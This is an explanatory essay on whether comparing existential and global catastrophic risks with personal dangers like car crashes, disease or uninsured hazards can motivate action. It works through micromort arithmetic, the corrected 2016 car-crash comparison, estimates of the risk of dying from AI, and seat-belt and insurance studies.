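# Whether comparisons with personal risk can motivate action on shared catastrophic risks

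## What is being compared when a global catastrophe is likened to a personal health risk?

Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its prospects. People who want more done about it often use a personal-risk analogy, which compares it to a familiar danger that one person faces, such as a disease, a car crash or a flight on an unsafe plane. They hope that people who would act on the personal danger will act on the shared one too.

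If a doctor tells a patient that she has a 1 percent chance of dying from an illness in the next ten years, and a citizen learns of a 1 percent chance, over the same period, of a catastrophe that kills everyone on Earth, both face the same individual risk of death, meaning the chance that a given person dies from a stated cause in a stated period. This risk is not trivial. *Assessing Risk Thresholds in Controlled Human Infection Models (CHIM)*, a paper on trials that deliberately infect volunteers, discusses a "1 percent standard" that David Resnik proposed as a limit on the risk to study participants, though it finds his derivation opaque and notes that no numerical threshold is universally accepted.

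The two cases differ in most other ways. The illness would kill at most one person, while the catastrophe would kill about eight billion, so its expected toll (the number of deaths multiplied by their probability) is 80 million. The evidence also differs. A doctor can count what happened to earlier patients with the same test result, but there are no earlier human extinctions to count. In *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of the possible causes, ÓhÉigeartaigh says that researchers must rely mainly on experts' subjective judgement for entirely unprecedented developments. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom observed that people learned to manage epidemics, earthquakes and car accidents by trial and error, which extinction does not permit. He suspected that human fear is badly calibrated to a danger that no one has ever witnessed.

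The patient and the citizen also differ in what they can do about the risk. The patient can take a drug, but the citizen faces a shared risk, which falls on everyone at once and which no one can escape by protecting only themselves. Reducing a shared risk is what economists call a public good, because it also protects people who paid nothing towards it, and Bostrom warned that markets may supply too little of it for that reason.

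### Extinction, existential catastrophe and global catastrophe

Bostrom sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global), intensity (endurable or terminal) and probability. A terminal risk is one that would annihilate its targets or cripple them irreversibly. His examples for a single person are death, permanent severe brain injury and a life sentence in prison. An existential risk has the same intensity but threatens all of humankind, so the original definition more or less included the comparison between a threat to one person and a threat to humanity.

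Extinction means that no humans remain. Existential catastrophe is a wider term that covers extinction and any other outcome that would, in Bostrom's words, "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life from Earth. Such an outcome need not kill anyone. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) object that a future in which people live sustainably and equitably for another billion years without major technological progress counts as an existential catastrophe under the original definition. They doubt that many people would equate such a future with extinction by nuclear war, and they want researchers to study extinction and catastrophe separately from the ethics of what makes a future good.

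That dispute matters for the analogy because an estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe is not an estimate of anyone's chance of dying. To use it as one, a writer has to assume how many people the catastrophe would kill. U.S. law avoids this problem because, since December 2022, the U.S. Code has limited "existential risk" to outcomes that would result in human extinction.

A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large part of humanity. How large is a matter of convention. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one proposal that sets the threshold at 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and another, from the Global Challenges Foundation, that sets it at the deaths of 10 percent of the world's population. Ten million deaths among eight billion people is about one person in 800, so if the victims were a random sample, an average person would have a 99.9 percent chance of surviving,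 compared with 90 percent at the higher threshold. The U.S. Code gives no number and refers to events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale".

### From the event to the individual

The basic formula is short:

*individual risk of death = chance of the event × share of people it kills*

For the citizen in the opening case, this is 1 percent × 100 percent, or 1 percent. But a 10 percent chance of a plague that kills a tenth of humanity also comes to 1 percent. Someone who cared only about their own survival would have no reason to prefer either prospect, although the plague would leave more than seven billion survivors and extinction would leave none. The individual figure therefore omits the feature that leads many people to regard extinction as special. This can be an advantage, because the listener does not need a view about future generations,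 but it also loses information.

Risks of this kind are easier to compare in micromorts, or one-in-a-million chances of death. The mathematics magazine Plus likens one micromort to the chance that 20 tossed coins all land heads. The decision analyst Ronald Howard coined the unit in 1980. His paper *Microrisks for Medical Decision Analysis* (1989) recommended it for decisions about treatment and noted that people at the time faced about 270 micromorts a year from motor vehicles. Running a marathon carries a risk of seven micromorts, according to Scientific American's *The Creepy Calculus of Measuring Death Risk*. A 1 percent risk of death is 10,000 micromorts, equal to about 37 years of exposure to traffic at Howard's rate.

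Micromorts need a unit of exposure, such as a marathon, a year or a flight, and according to Plus, the published figures are averages over a population, not any particular person's risk. The averaging matters a good deal for catastrophes that spare some places. In March 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, the forecasting group Samotsvety (2022) asked whether people should leave large cities. It pooled the views of eight forecasters on the risk of dying in a nuclear explosion in London within a month. In its simplest model, the chance of a nuclear exchange between Russia and NATO that month was 0.067 percent. The chance that London would then be hit was 18 percent, the chance that a well-informed resident would fail to get out in time was 25 percent, and the chance of dying if the bomb fell was 78 percent. Multiplying the four gives about 24 micromorts.

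For someone with 50 years left to live, a risk of 24 micromorts is an expected loss of roughly ten hours. Samotsvety did not recommend leaving. The individual forecasts ranged from 7 to 61 micromorts even after the group excluded the highest and lowest, so the estimate of 24 is much less certain than Howard's figure for cars, which is based on past deaths.

Risk also builds up. If an event has probability *p* in each period, and the periods are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in *n* periods is

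*1 − (1 − p)^n*

The term in brackets is the chance of getting through one period, and raising it to the power *n* gives the chance of getting through all of them. A risk of 1 percent a year comes to 26 percent over 30 years. (Adding the yearly risks would give 30 percent, which counts some futures twice.) The formula assumes that *p* is constant, but it often changes. Samotsvety expected the crisis of 2022 to become less acute, so it would be a mistake to apply that one month's risk to every month for decades.

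### Three probabilities

Much of the confusion about personal-risk analogies comes from treating three different probabilities as one: the chance that the catastrophe happens (*p*), the chance that it kills a particular person if it does happen (*s*), and the chance that this person's own act prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened (*d*). The person's risk of death is *p × s*. Trying to prevent the catastrophe reduces that risk by only *d × s*, and *p* can be large enough to alarm her even when *d* is close to zero.

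If a drug halves the patient's risk of death, taking it lowers her risk by 5,000 micromorts. If the citizen's best effort has a one-in-a-billion chance of averting the catastrophe, a figure chosen purely for illustration, it lowers her risk by a thousandth of a micromort. The two women started with the same risk of death, but the patient's precaution reduces her own risk by five million times as much as the citizen's does.

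The Londoner of 2022 was in a position between theirs. She could have cut her own *s* sharply by moving to the countryside, but this would not have changed *p*. Most of the disasters that people use as comparisons allow some step of this sort, such as wearing a seat belt, getting a vaccine or choosing a different airline. Extinction does not, because *s* is 1 wherever a person lives.

### What the analogies are for

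Writers reach for different personal dangers because they want different conclusions, and an objection that sinks one analogy may leave another untouched.

The simplest practice is to set odds of death side by side, to show only that people should notice the risk. A 2016 essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) lists estimates for catastrophes and ordinary dangers, then concludes that people should be "more worried about existential risks" than about any of the others. Health communicators have long made comparisons of this type, and with reason. *Updating the Know Your Chances Website to Include Smoking Status*, a paper about a risk-comparison site run by the US National Cancer Institute, criticises a television programme for reporting 52,000 new cases of thyroid cancer a year without giving the size of the population. The paper argues that viewers need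 to know the size of a threat and have other risks to compare it with. *p* and *s* are enough for this purpose, but the comparison does not yet show what anyone should do.

Comparisons with a diagnosis or with insurance go further because they imply that one should take precautions. A person who learns of a heart condition changes her diet, and a homeowner pays every year to insure against a fire that will probably never happen. But fire insurance pays out after a fire and doesn't make one less likely, and no policy can pay out after extinction. Bostrom remarks in a footnote that only a fool would bet on human extinction, since the winner could never collect. The insurance analogy can still support spending on prevention, or on measures that help some people survive, but the case for that spending depends on whether it works.

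The natural response to an unsafe flight or a round of Russian roulette is to refuse. These comparisons suit a danger that somebody is about to create, and they work only if refusing is safe. Surgery suits the opposite case, where a patient accepts one risk to escape a worse one. Howard's own worked example is of this second kind. Doctors suspect a malformation in the blood vessels of a woman's head, and she must decide whether to have a hazardous X-ray examination of them. Which comparison fits a global catastrophe depends on what happens if humanity does nothing, and that is a question of fact that can't be answered by comparison.

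Finally, some writers treat humanity itself as the patient, or as an imprudent adolescent who takes risks with a long life ahead of him. On this view, humanity should act as one agent and look after its future. The comparison seems to avoid the problem of a tiny *d*, since the whole species can do far more than any one member, but it does so only by assuming coordination that is missing in practice. ÓhÉigeartaigh also reports the complaint that treating humanity as a single agent hides who causes a danger and who is exposed to it. For example, a few states build nuclear arsenals that threaten people in every country, including people who, unlike the adolescent, did not choose to take the risk.

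### What it would mean to be motivated

"Motivate" is also ambiguous. An analogy might lead someone to judge that a risk is serious, to support public measures such as a treaty or a research budget, or to make a personal sacrifice, such as giving money, changing career or moving house. Success in one sense is weak evidence of success in another, because someone can agree that a danger is serious without giving anything up, while changing career may mean giving up a great deal.

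Authors do not always say which sense they have in mind. Todd's *The case for reducing existential risk*, an article for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, was mainly concerned with the second. Looking back in 2022, he described the approach as making a case on which "everyone should agree we should invest more", whether or not they accept longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority because so many people may live in it. Samotsvety's calculation served the third sense, in its self-protective form, and the answer was to stay put. Converting a frightening headline into a personal risk estimate may therefore not lead people to act.

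### The argument in steps

Stripped of its images, the general argument runs roughly as follows.

1. People can estimate *p* and *s* for some catastrophe well enough to use the result.
2. The individual risk of death from it, *p × s*, is at least as large as some ordinary personal risk, *R*.
3. A reasonable person who faced *R* would take precautions, even at some cost.
4. What justifies those precautions is the size of the risk, so a shared danger of the same size gives that person an equally good reason to act.
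5. Some act open to that person lowers the shared risk by enough to be worth its cost.
6. So a person who would take precautions against *R* should act on the catastrophe too.

The third premise is about what a reasonable person would do, which is easily confused with what people actually do. Perhaps most people are unconcerned by *R*. The analogy might then be sound as advice but fail to motivate anyone.

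Whether the fifth premise is needed depends on what "motivate" means. If the aim is only to convince people that the risk is serious, the argument works without it. If the aim is to win support for public measures, the premise can be rewritten so that the act is a government's. Then *d* is the effect of a whole programme, and the citizen's cost falls to her share of the taxes. The premise is needed as it stands only if the aim is to get her to act at her own expense for her own safety, in which case *d* is as small as the effect of one person among eight billion.

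## How likely is a person to die in a global catastrophe, compared with ordinary causes?

The second premise is that a person's risk of dying in a global catastrophe is at least as large as some ordinary risk that reasonable people guard against. Writers who put numbers on this premise usually use road accidents for the comparison. The best-known attempt needed a correction within days, although its arithmetic was right.

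### The car-crash comparison of 2016

*Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* is a report by Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and three colleagues from two Oxford groups, the Global Priorities Project and the Future of Humanity Institute. In *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events*, the risk-communication consultant Peter Sandman (2016) traced how the report presented one figure. Its text stated that the Stern Review, a British government study of the economics of climate change, had "suggested a 0.1% chance of human extinction each year". A full-page quotation in large type called this figure an estimate and said that, if it was correct, a typical person was over five times as likely to die in an extinction event as in a car crash.

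On 29 April 2016, The Atlantic published an article by Robinson Meyer with that comparison in its subtitle, but without the "if". Fortune followed on 4 May with *Don't Worry About Car Crashes, You're Just Going to Die* (Geier, 2016).

An American's chance of dying in a car crash was 1 in 9,395 a year, or 106 micromorts. A 0.1 percent chance of extinction is 1,000 micromorts, because extinction kills everyone, and that is 9.4 times the road risk. "More than five times" was therefore cautious given the inputs, although the road figure was American and the claim was about a "typical person". Sandman noticed that it was also cautious because the report counted any event that kills a tenth of humanity as a global catastrophe, and such events must be at least as likely as extinction.

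The trouble was that Stern had never offered the 0.1 percent as an estimate. He needed a discount rate, the rate at which an economic model gives less weight to wellbeing the later it occurs. He thought it wrong to care less about people merely because they live later, and he accepted discounting only because future people may never exist. So he assumed a fixed 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year, which gives wellbeing a century from now about 90 percent of the weight of wellbeing today. As a forecast, the number would be odd, because it implies that humanity has a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting another 10,000 years, roughly as long as people have farmed.

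A mathematician pointed this out in a scathing critique on Tumblr, according to *The end is nigh!* (Cook, 2016), which quotes the verdict that the Future of Humanity Institute "seems very confused re: the future of humanity". The Global Priorities Project posted an errata notice that accepted the basic point and linked to the critique. It also got The Atlantic to change its text and add a note, in which the magazine admitted that the article had presented a modelling assumption "as a vetted scholarly estimate". The note misprinted the 0.1 percent figure as ".01".

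Sandman thought the group had done as much as anyone could reasonably expect, and that its wider point still held: people take precautions against car crashes although they know the odds are low, so they might do the same for catastrophes. That is a fair defence of the report's purpose, but the correction left the ratio without evidence to support it, because an assumption chosen to make an economic model work is not evidence about how people will die.

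The comparison continued to appear after it was corrected. The IEET essay, first published in June 2016, acknowledged that Stern's figure was an assumption, then replaced it with other estimates: 19 percent this century from a survey at a 2008 conference, at least 25 percent from Bostrom, and 50 percent from the astronomer Martin Rees. It concluded that an average person was 19, 25 or even 50 times more likely to encounter an existential catastrophe than to die in a car accident. The comparison holds only if *s* is 1, but Rees was writing about the survival of civilisation and Bostrom about existential catastrophe, not extinction. Vice's undated article *The Looming Extinction of Humankind, Explained* still gave the ratio as at least 9.5.

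### A second critique, and what history alone supports

The statistician Salil Mehta (2016) objected in *Atrocious Math Mars Atlantic “Mass Extinction” Article* that the comparison set a risk over 100 years against lives shorter than that, since the average living American had about 43 years left. This is a good objection to the IEET essay, which compared a 9.5 percent risk of extinction per century with the risk from 80 years of driving. It does not affect the original ratio, which divides one annual risk by another. Over 43 years, the assumed extinction risk is 4.2 percent and the road risk is 0.46 percent, so the extinction risk is still about nine times as high.

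Mehta also objected that neither risk is uniform. Crashes cause a larger share of deaths among young people than among old people. He is right about that, but his correction is hard to defend. He cut the 0.1 percent to 0.02 percent by taking two-thirds of it, because lives are shorter than a century, and then a third of the result, because he thought such a rare event would be less likely in the early years. An annual rate does not depend on how long people live, so the first step does not apply. The second is inconsistent with a Poisson process, the usual model for rare independent events, in which the chance is the same every year. Even 0.02 percent would be about twice the road risk.

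He added some history, which the original comparison lacked. By his count, only two events in the past 2,000 years killed 15 percent or more of the world's population, the last one 700 years ago. He thought the report's threshold was 15 percent, but it was 10. Sandman also counts two events above 10 percent, both pandemics.

Two events in 2,000 years is a rate of 0.1 percent a year. That equals Stern's assumption, but these events killed only part of humanity. If such an event kills a tenth of all people, the individual risk of death is 0.1 percent × 10 percent, or 100 micromorts a year, which is almost exactly the American road figure. If it kills a quarter, the risk is 250 micromorts. Comparing catastrophes with car crashes therefore doesn't require an estimate of extinction risk. The result is rough, since two events are a tiny sample. Medicine has improved since the fourteenth century,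 and laboratories can now alter pathogens in ways that nature did not.

### Andrew Leigh's one in six

The Australian politician and economist Andrew Leigh revived the comparison with a different estimate of catastrophic risk. According to the publisher's description of his book *What's the Worst That Could Happen?* (2021, paperback 2024), a typical US resident has a 1 in 6 chance of dying from a catastrophic event, which makes such a death fifteen times as likely as a fatal car crash and thirty-one times as likely as murder. The 1 in 6 figure is the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next century.

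The factor of fifteen is roughly right. Spread evenly over 100 years, a 1 in 6 risk comes to about 0.18 percent a year, or 1,800 micromorts, which is 17 times the American road figure for 2016. *What's the worst that could happen?*, a summary of the book by the Academy of the Social Sciences in Australia, applies the same factor to a typical Australian. It can hold for both countries only if their roads are equally deadly. The summary is more careful than the book in making the claim conditional, with an opening "if".

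The weak point is again the step from the chance of the event to one person's chance of dying in it. In the Lowy Institute's *What's the worst that could happen?*, Leigh describes Ord's number as the chance of a "species-ending event" and compares it to a game of Russian roulette that humanity plays once a century. In a May lecture, the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), he defines extinction as "No survivors, no recovery, no second act" and puts the odds of it at 1 in 6. Later in the lecture he describes the number as the chance of an existential catastrophe, which is what Ord meant, and attributes about 10 percentage points of it to AI and 3 to engineered pandemics.

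An annual risk of 1,800 micromorts from existential catastrophe would fall to the level of the risk from road accidents only if the average catastrophe killed fewer than 6 percent of the people alive at the time. So if Ord's estimate is roughly right, catastrophe could still be the larger danger even if the ratio of fifteen is badly wrong.

### AI as a reason to die young

In 2022 a pseudonymous writer on an online forum, a 23-year-old man living in the UK, argued that AI was the most likely reason he would die young. He wanted to show that the danger matters to people who are already alive, so people can take it seriously without accepting longtermism. His calculation had five steps.

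1. From a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra he took the probability, for each coming year, that artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) first arrives in that year.
2. He multiplied each of these by 7.9 percent, the chance of an existential catastrophe given AGI, which he drew from a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith.
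3. Adding up the results to 2052 gave him a 3.7 percent chance of dying from AI within 30 years.
4. UK life tables gave him a 5.3 percent chance of dying from anything else in the same period. He called these "natural causes", though the tables include accidents and suicides.
5. He divided 3.7 by the sum of the two, which is 9.0, and got 41 percent.

So if he died within 30 years, the chance that AI would be the cause was 41 percent. (Since 3.7 is 47 percent of 7.9, the forecast must have put the chance of AGI by 2052 at about 47 percent.) The other causes together accounted for 59 percent, so to conclude that AI was the most likely single cause, he also relied on the fact that no other cause makes up more than a quarter of ordinary deaths. A quarter of his 5.3 percent chance of dying from those causes is 1.3 percent, about a third of the figure for AI.

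One commenter pointed out that the sum for AI is slightly too high because it includes some futures in which the man has already died of something else. Correcting this barely changes the answer.

The same commenter's main objection was that the 41 percent should not motivate anyone. On the post's assumptions, the writer has a 91 percent chance of reaching 53. The 41 percent applies only to the 9 percent of cases in which he dies sooner, and people who die young naturally die of things that kill young people. Bus accidents also cause far more early deaths than Alzheimer's disease does, but a young man shouldn't worry more about buses than about Alzheimer's for that reason. Only someone who placed no value on his life after 2052 should look at early deaths alone.

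The result depends strongly on the choice of 30 years. Over a long enough period, everyone dies of something, and the share of deaths due to AI can then be no higher than 7.9 percent. The writer listed this among his caveats and admitted that conditioning on an early death heavily inflated the numbers.

He also had a partial answer, which is that an early death takes away more years of life than a late one. A man who avoids being hit by a bus at 23 probably gains about 60 years, whereas a man who avoids Alzheimer's will soon die of something else. That is a reason to give early deaths extra weight, but not to ignore all the others. Counting the expected years of life lost avoids the problem. If the AI deaths come at 38 on average, halfway through the period, and each victim would otherwise have lived to 80, a 3.7 percent risk means an expected loss of about a year and a half. This figure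 sounds less dramatic than 41 percent, but it does not depend on young men's risk of dying from other causes.

Another commenter pointed out that Carlsmith's report is mainly about humanity losing power to AI systems, which need not kill everyone. Leigh's comparison has the same problem. If a given person has only a 50 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe, the 3.7 percent falls to 1.85 percent and the 41 percent to 26 percent.

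The post also left out catastrophes that kill many people but not all, as the writer conceded in a later edit. He had assumed that other global dangers were negligible because they seemed small as *existential* risks, but a pandemic that kills between 10 and 50 percent of humanity may be much more likely than one that kills everyone. As a hypothetical example, a 5 percent chance within 30 years of a pandemic that kills 30 percent of humanity would add 1.5 percentage points to everyone's risk of death, more than any single ordinary cause adds for a man of 23. Such a pandemic might barely appear on a list of existential risks. The writer concluded that nobody should use his post to rank AI above other global catastrophes.

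The result also depends heavily on age. Suppose that a man of 60 has, to take a round number, a 75 percent chance of dying from ordinary causes in the next 30 years. His risk from AI is no higher than the younger man's, but it makes up at most 5 percent of his chance of dying. Young people's ordinary risks can also be worse than the average for all ages. One commenter put the two leading causes of death among college-aged Americans, suicide and vehicle accidents, at about 1 in 6,000 a year each, or 167 micromorts. The post's figure for AI averages roughly 1,250 micromorts a year over the 30 years, which would exceed both.

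The writer also conceded that his inputs were plausibly much too high, because almost everyone who had seriously analysed the question was already inclined to worry about it. He assumed that the danger would be the same whenever AGI arrived, although he expected an early arrival to be worse, and he used current death rates, although he expected medicine to improve. He doubted that the numbers gave anyone a purely selfish reason to work on the problem. His personal guesses were nevertheless higher than his inputs. He put the chance of catastrophe given AGI at 25 percent and the chance of AGI by 2040 at 50 percent. Those guesses would put his risk of dying in such a catastrophe by 2052 at 12.5 percent or more, over twice his risk of dying from everything else.

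### The same calculation with newer estimates

Leigh's 2026 lecture includes two more recent sets of estimates. In a survey that Grace and colleagues published in 2025, 2,778 researchers with papers in leading AI venues estimated the chance of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording, and between 41 and 51 percent of respondents put the chance above 10 percent. Also in 2025, Growiec and Prettner collected estimates from researchers and industry figures that range from zero to around 20 percent or more. A low case of 5 percent and a high case of 20 percent therefore cover much of the disagreement, though not its extremes.

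The Australian Treasury text doesn't date these numbers, so the calculation has to assume a timing. The table keeps the 47 percent chance that AGI arrives within 30 years and the 5.3 percent risk that a 23-year-old British man dies from other causes. The percentages are new calculations from these inputs, not published forecasts. The third and fifth columns give AI's share of all deaths within the 30 years, calculated as in the post.

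| Chance of catastrophe from AI | Risk of death in 30 years if everyone dies | AI's share of early deaths | Risk of death in 30 years if half die | AI's share of early deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent (low case) | 2.3 percent | 31 percent | 1.2 percent | 18 percent |
| 7.9 percent (the 2022 post) | 3.7 percent | 41 percent | 1.9 percent | 26 percent |
| 10 percent | 4.7 percent | 47 percent | 2.3 percent | 31 percent |
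| 20 percent (high case) | 9.4 percent | 64 percent | 4.7 percent | 47 percent |

The numbers would be larger for anyone who expects AGI sooner. If AGI were certain to arrive within the 30 years, and any catastrophe killed everyone, AI's share would rise to 49 percent in the low case and 79 percent in the high one. The life table matters much less, since moving the 5.3 percent up or down by half a point shifts the 31 percent in the first row by only about two points. Some of the people in Growiec and Prettner's collection give an estimate of zero, which makes every entry zero. These calculations show what follows if an estimate is right. Whether estimates that vary this much among experts can guide a decision is a separate problem.

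Over 30 years, an American's chance of dying on the roads is about 0.32 percent. With the timing used in the table, AI would match that if the chance of catastrophe were 0.7 percent and everyone died, or 1.4 percent if half did. Most of the published estimates could therefore be much lower and still imply that AI is more dangerous than driving. For AI to be the most likely single cause of an early death, its risk would have to exceed the 1.3 percent from the largest ordinary cause. That requires a chance of catastrophe above about 2.8 percent if everyone dies, or 5.7 percent if half do. In the low case, AI is more dangerous than driving but is not the most likely cause of an early death.

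Neither claim implies that an early death is likely. Even in the high case, with no survivors, the man of 23 has about an 86 percent chance of reaching 53. The comparison can still support the second premise. Road deaths are a convenient standard because drivers take precautions against them, but Sandman doubts that the odds are what motivates them. He says most people started wearing seat belts to avoid a fine and to set an example for their children.

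## Do small personal risks move people to protect themselves?

Writers who use the personal-risk analogy often go beyond its third premise and assume that most people already take precautions against small dangers and only need to extend the habit to larger ones. Seat belts are a good test of that assumption because they take almost no effort to wear and they work. Around 1980, fewer than 11 percent of U.S. motorists wore them, according to Schwalm and Slovic's *Development and Test of a Motivational Approach and Materials* (1982). Most people knew that belts prevent injuries, so ignorance was not the main reason for leaving them off.

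### One trip and a lifetime of trips

In *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1978) tried to explain why people who valued their lives didn't wear seat belts. They estimated that an American car traveller had about a 1 in 3.5 million chance of dying on each trip (0.29 micromorts) and about a 1 in 100,000 chance of a disabling injury. Because accidents are so rare, drivers learn from experience that wearing a belt brings effort and discomfort with no visible benefit, and that they can leave it off and almost never be hurt as a result.

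They also argued that people have a limited capacity for worry. Anyone who guarded against every unlikely threat, such as a falling elevator or a bursting dam, would get nothing else done, so people sensibly ignore dangers whose probability is close to zero. Many drivers also think the odds do not apply to them. In surveys from several countries, between 75 and 90 percent of drivers rated themselves better than average.

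The remedy they proposed was to lengthen the period. At 800 trips a year, an American makes 40,000 trips in 50 years of driving. The formula for accumulated risk then gives

*1 − (1 − 1/3,500,000)^40,000 ≈ 1.1 percent*

for a fatal accident, and about 33 percent for at least one disabling injury.

Slovic and colleagues tested whether these figures would persuade people. They recruited 79 people, mostly students, through a university newspaper in Oregon, and gave 41 of them the odds for a single trip and the other 38 the odds for a lifetime. Only 10 percent of the single-trip group expected to change their use of seat belts, while 39 percent of the lifetime group expected to wear them more. Compulsory protection (either belts or air bags) had the support of 54 percent of the single-trip group and 78 percent of the lifetime group.

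The group given the single-trip odds also read that wearing belts was "just not necessary", while the group given the lifetime odds read that it was "quite important". Any difference between the groups could therefore have come from the odds or from the advice. A better experiment would have paired each set of odds with each argument, or left the arguments out. Everyone later read both versions, and 80 percent found the lifetime one more convincing, but the versions still differed in both odds and advice. The researchers also warned that a favourable attitude might not survive thousands of safe trips.

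The lifetime figure is also an odd reason to wear a seat belt, because the effort grows in proportion to the risk. Someone who drives 40,000 times has to fasten the belt 40,000 times to get the full benefit, so the balance between effort and risk is the same as on a single trip. If lifetime odds persuade people, it is probably because the number is large enough to notice. Writers on catastrophe do the same thing when they quote a risk per century. Ord's 1 in 6 sounds far more alarming than the equivalent 0.18 percent a year.

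### Testing the message on drivers

Four years later, Schwalm and Slovic ran a larger test for the US government's road-safety agency. They recruited 285 people aged 18 to 23 and randomly assigned them to eight groups of about 36. Four groups saw or heard an announcement three times. The announcer told drivers that they would make more than 45,000 trips in their lives and that one in three drivers would be seriously injured. Some versions ended by asking the audience to promise to buckle up. Many participants disliked this request, and one participant called it "Boy Scout-ish".

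The fifth group got all four versions and then phoned a recording of the announcement 16 times over the next month, at two dollars a call. The sixth watched a film in which crash survivors praised their seat belts, and the seventh watched a film about drunk driving that never mentioned belts. The last group got no message. Everyone filled in a questionnaire at the start and again a month later. An observer posing as a parking attendant noted who was wearing a belt on arrival and departure at both sessions.

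In the table, a net change is the percentage of people whose answer rose minus the percentage whose answer fell. The observed figures in the first row are simple averages of the four groups.

| Group | Concern about a crash, net change after a month | Self-reported belt use, net change after a month | Observed belt use, first arrival to last departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime message (four groups) | +2 | +15 | 17 to 27 percent |
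| Lifetime message and 16 calls | +35 | +28 | 9 to 26 percent |
| Film of crash survivors | +9 | +6 | 16 to 32 percent |
| Film about drunk driving | −19 | +14 | 15 to 34 percent |
| No message | −20 | −2 | 6 to 30 percent |

The self-reports support the lifetime message, especially with heavy repetition, but even this evidence is mixed because the film about drunk driving did almost as well as three exposures to the lifetime message. The group that made 16 paid calls also had an obvious reason to tell the researchers what they seemed to want to hear. Schwalm and Slovic defended the self-reports by arguing that people who exaggerate would do so equally before and after, so the measured change would still be accurate. But a month of messages about belts could easily increase the exaggeration.

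In the observations, however, belt use rose least in the groups that got the ordinary lifetime message and most in the group that got no message. The groups were too small for this ranking to mean much. (The 6 percent at the start of the last row was probably two people.) Across the whole sample, belt use almost doubled, from 14.4 to 28.5 percent. But nothing in these figures suggests that the lifetime odds caused the rise, and the researchers said they could not attribute it to any message.

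The researchers considered two explanations for the increase in belt use. Participants might have guessed what the parking attendant was doing, or the questionnaire might have prompted them to think about belts. It included questions such as how many people in a thousand would die on the roads over a lifetime of driving, so it was a kind of risk message. The researchers then invited 30 more people to fill in a questionnaire about video games, with the same attendant outside. One person arrived wearing a belt, and only that person left wearing one. The attendant alone evidently did not make people buckle up. But people who had just answered questions about belts might have been more likely to guess what the attendant was doing, so the increase could still have come from feeling watched.

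Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985) cited this experiment in a later review, *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior*, as a sign that lifetime-risk messages "can increase actual seat belt use". The self-reports are consistent with this claim, but the observations do not support it.

People can evidently remember a risk accurately after it has stopped worrying them. A month after receiving the ordinary lifetime message, 87 percent of people could still pick out the one-in-three figure. Their concern about being hurt had risen by a net 21 points at first, but only 2 points of that increase remained. Concern in the group that received no message fell by 20 points over the same month, so the message may have slowed a general decline.

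The second result is that no message in the 1982 study made participants more favourable to a fine for not wearing a seat belt, and after a month opinion in every group had moved against it. In the 1978 study, people who read lifetime odds had been more willing to accept compulsory protection. The 1982 participants were young, and about a third had strongly opposed such laws from the start. The finding is still discouraging for writers who hope that a comparison with personal risk will at least build support for public measures.

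### Small losses and ruin

Insurance is the clearest case of choosing between a small certain cost and a small chance of disaster. Slovic and colleagues described an experiment in which people managed an imaginary farm and decided whether to insure it against five natural hazards. Each hazard had an expected loss of $495, and each policy cost $500. The hazards ranged from a 0.2 percent chance of losing $247,500, enough to lose the farm, to a 25 percent chance of losing $1,980.

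The players were more likely to insure against a likely small loss than an unlikely ruinous one, the reverse of what standard economic theory predicts. The hazard that would have cost them the farm was insured against by 33 percent of players, and the most likely and least serious hazard by 73 percent. For the hazards in between, with chances of 1, 5 and 10 percent, 45, 52 and 49 percent bought insurance, respectively.

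Nobody lost a real farm, so the players may have taken ruin too lightly. But homeowners behaved in much the same way. Few bought flood insurance even when the US government subsidised 90 percent of the premium. Most of those interviewed expected no help at all after a flood, so hope of a government rescue probably doesn't explain why so few bought it. According to Slovic and colleagues, most seemed never to have considered how they would recover.

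People gave two reasons for such choices. They did not want to worry about unlikely events, and they saw insurance as an investment, so a policy that would probably never pay out looked like a waste of money. Considering the risk over a longer period helps with the first problem. A flood with a 1 percent chance of happening in any year has a 22 percent chance of happening at least once in 25 years, and in the laboratory people became more willing to insure when they considered a longer period. These were actual decisions, though only in a game.

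Extinction, like the hazard that most players left uninsured, has a low annual probability and would mean losing everything. The size of the loss did little to persuade these players, though advocates often stress how much humanity would lose. This evidence suggests that a comparison is more likely to move people if it makes the event seem probable than if it makes it seem enormous. The reaction to nuclear power fits this explanation, since Slovic and colleagues thought people feared reactor accidents because news coverage had led them to believe a catastrophe was quite probable.

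People can also easily believe that a danger is common without feeling exposed to it. Slovic and colleagues describe a study in which participants were told that motor accidents killed about 50,000 Americans a year, then estimated the number of deaths from 40 other causes. On average, they thought that accidents of all kinds killed as many people as disease, but disease killed about 15 times as many. Americans thus tended to overrate accidents as a cause of death at a time when very few of them wore seat belts. They read about accidents that happened to other people, and each safe trip reinforced their belief that they were good drivers.

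### Threat and efficacy

Frightened people may still do nothing to protect themselves, and protection motivation theory is one psychological explanation. According to the theory, people act when they think a danger is serious and likely to affect them, and also think they can cope with it. Their judgment about coping includes response efficacy, the belief that a protective step works, and self-efficacy, the belief that they can carry it out.

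The psychologist Kim Witte's extended parallel process model gives fear a larger role. People ignore the message if the threat seems trivial, but if it seems serious they become afraid, and what they do next depends on efficacy. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy in Interactive Digital Narrative*, a trial of stories intended to discourage heavy drinking, describes the model's two responses. In danger control, people act to reduce the danger, while in fear control they reduce the unpleasant feeling instead, for example by rejecting the message.

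Suppose a doctor warns a smoker that he has a high risk of lung disease. If the smoker believes that quitting would help and that he can quit, the fear gives him a reason to try. If he has already failed five times, a more frightening warning may only lead him to avoid the doctor. The same theory would predict that messages about global catastrophe work poorly, since few people think they can do much to prevent one.

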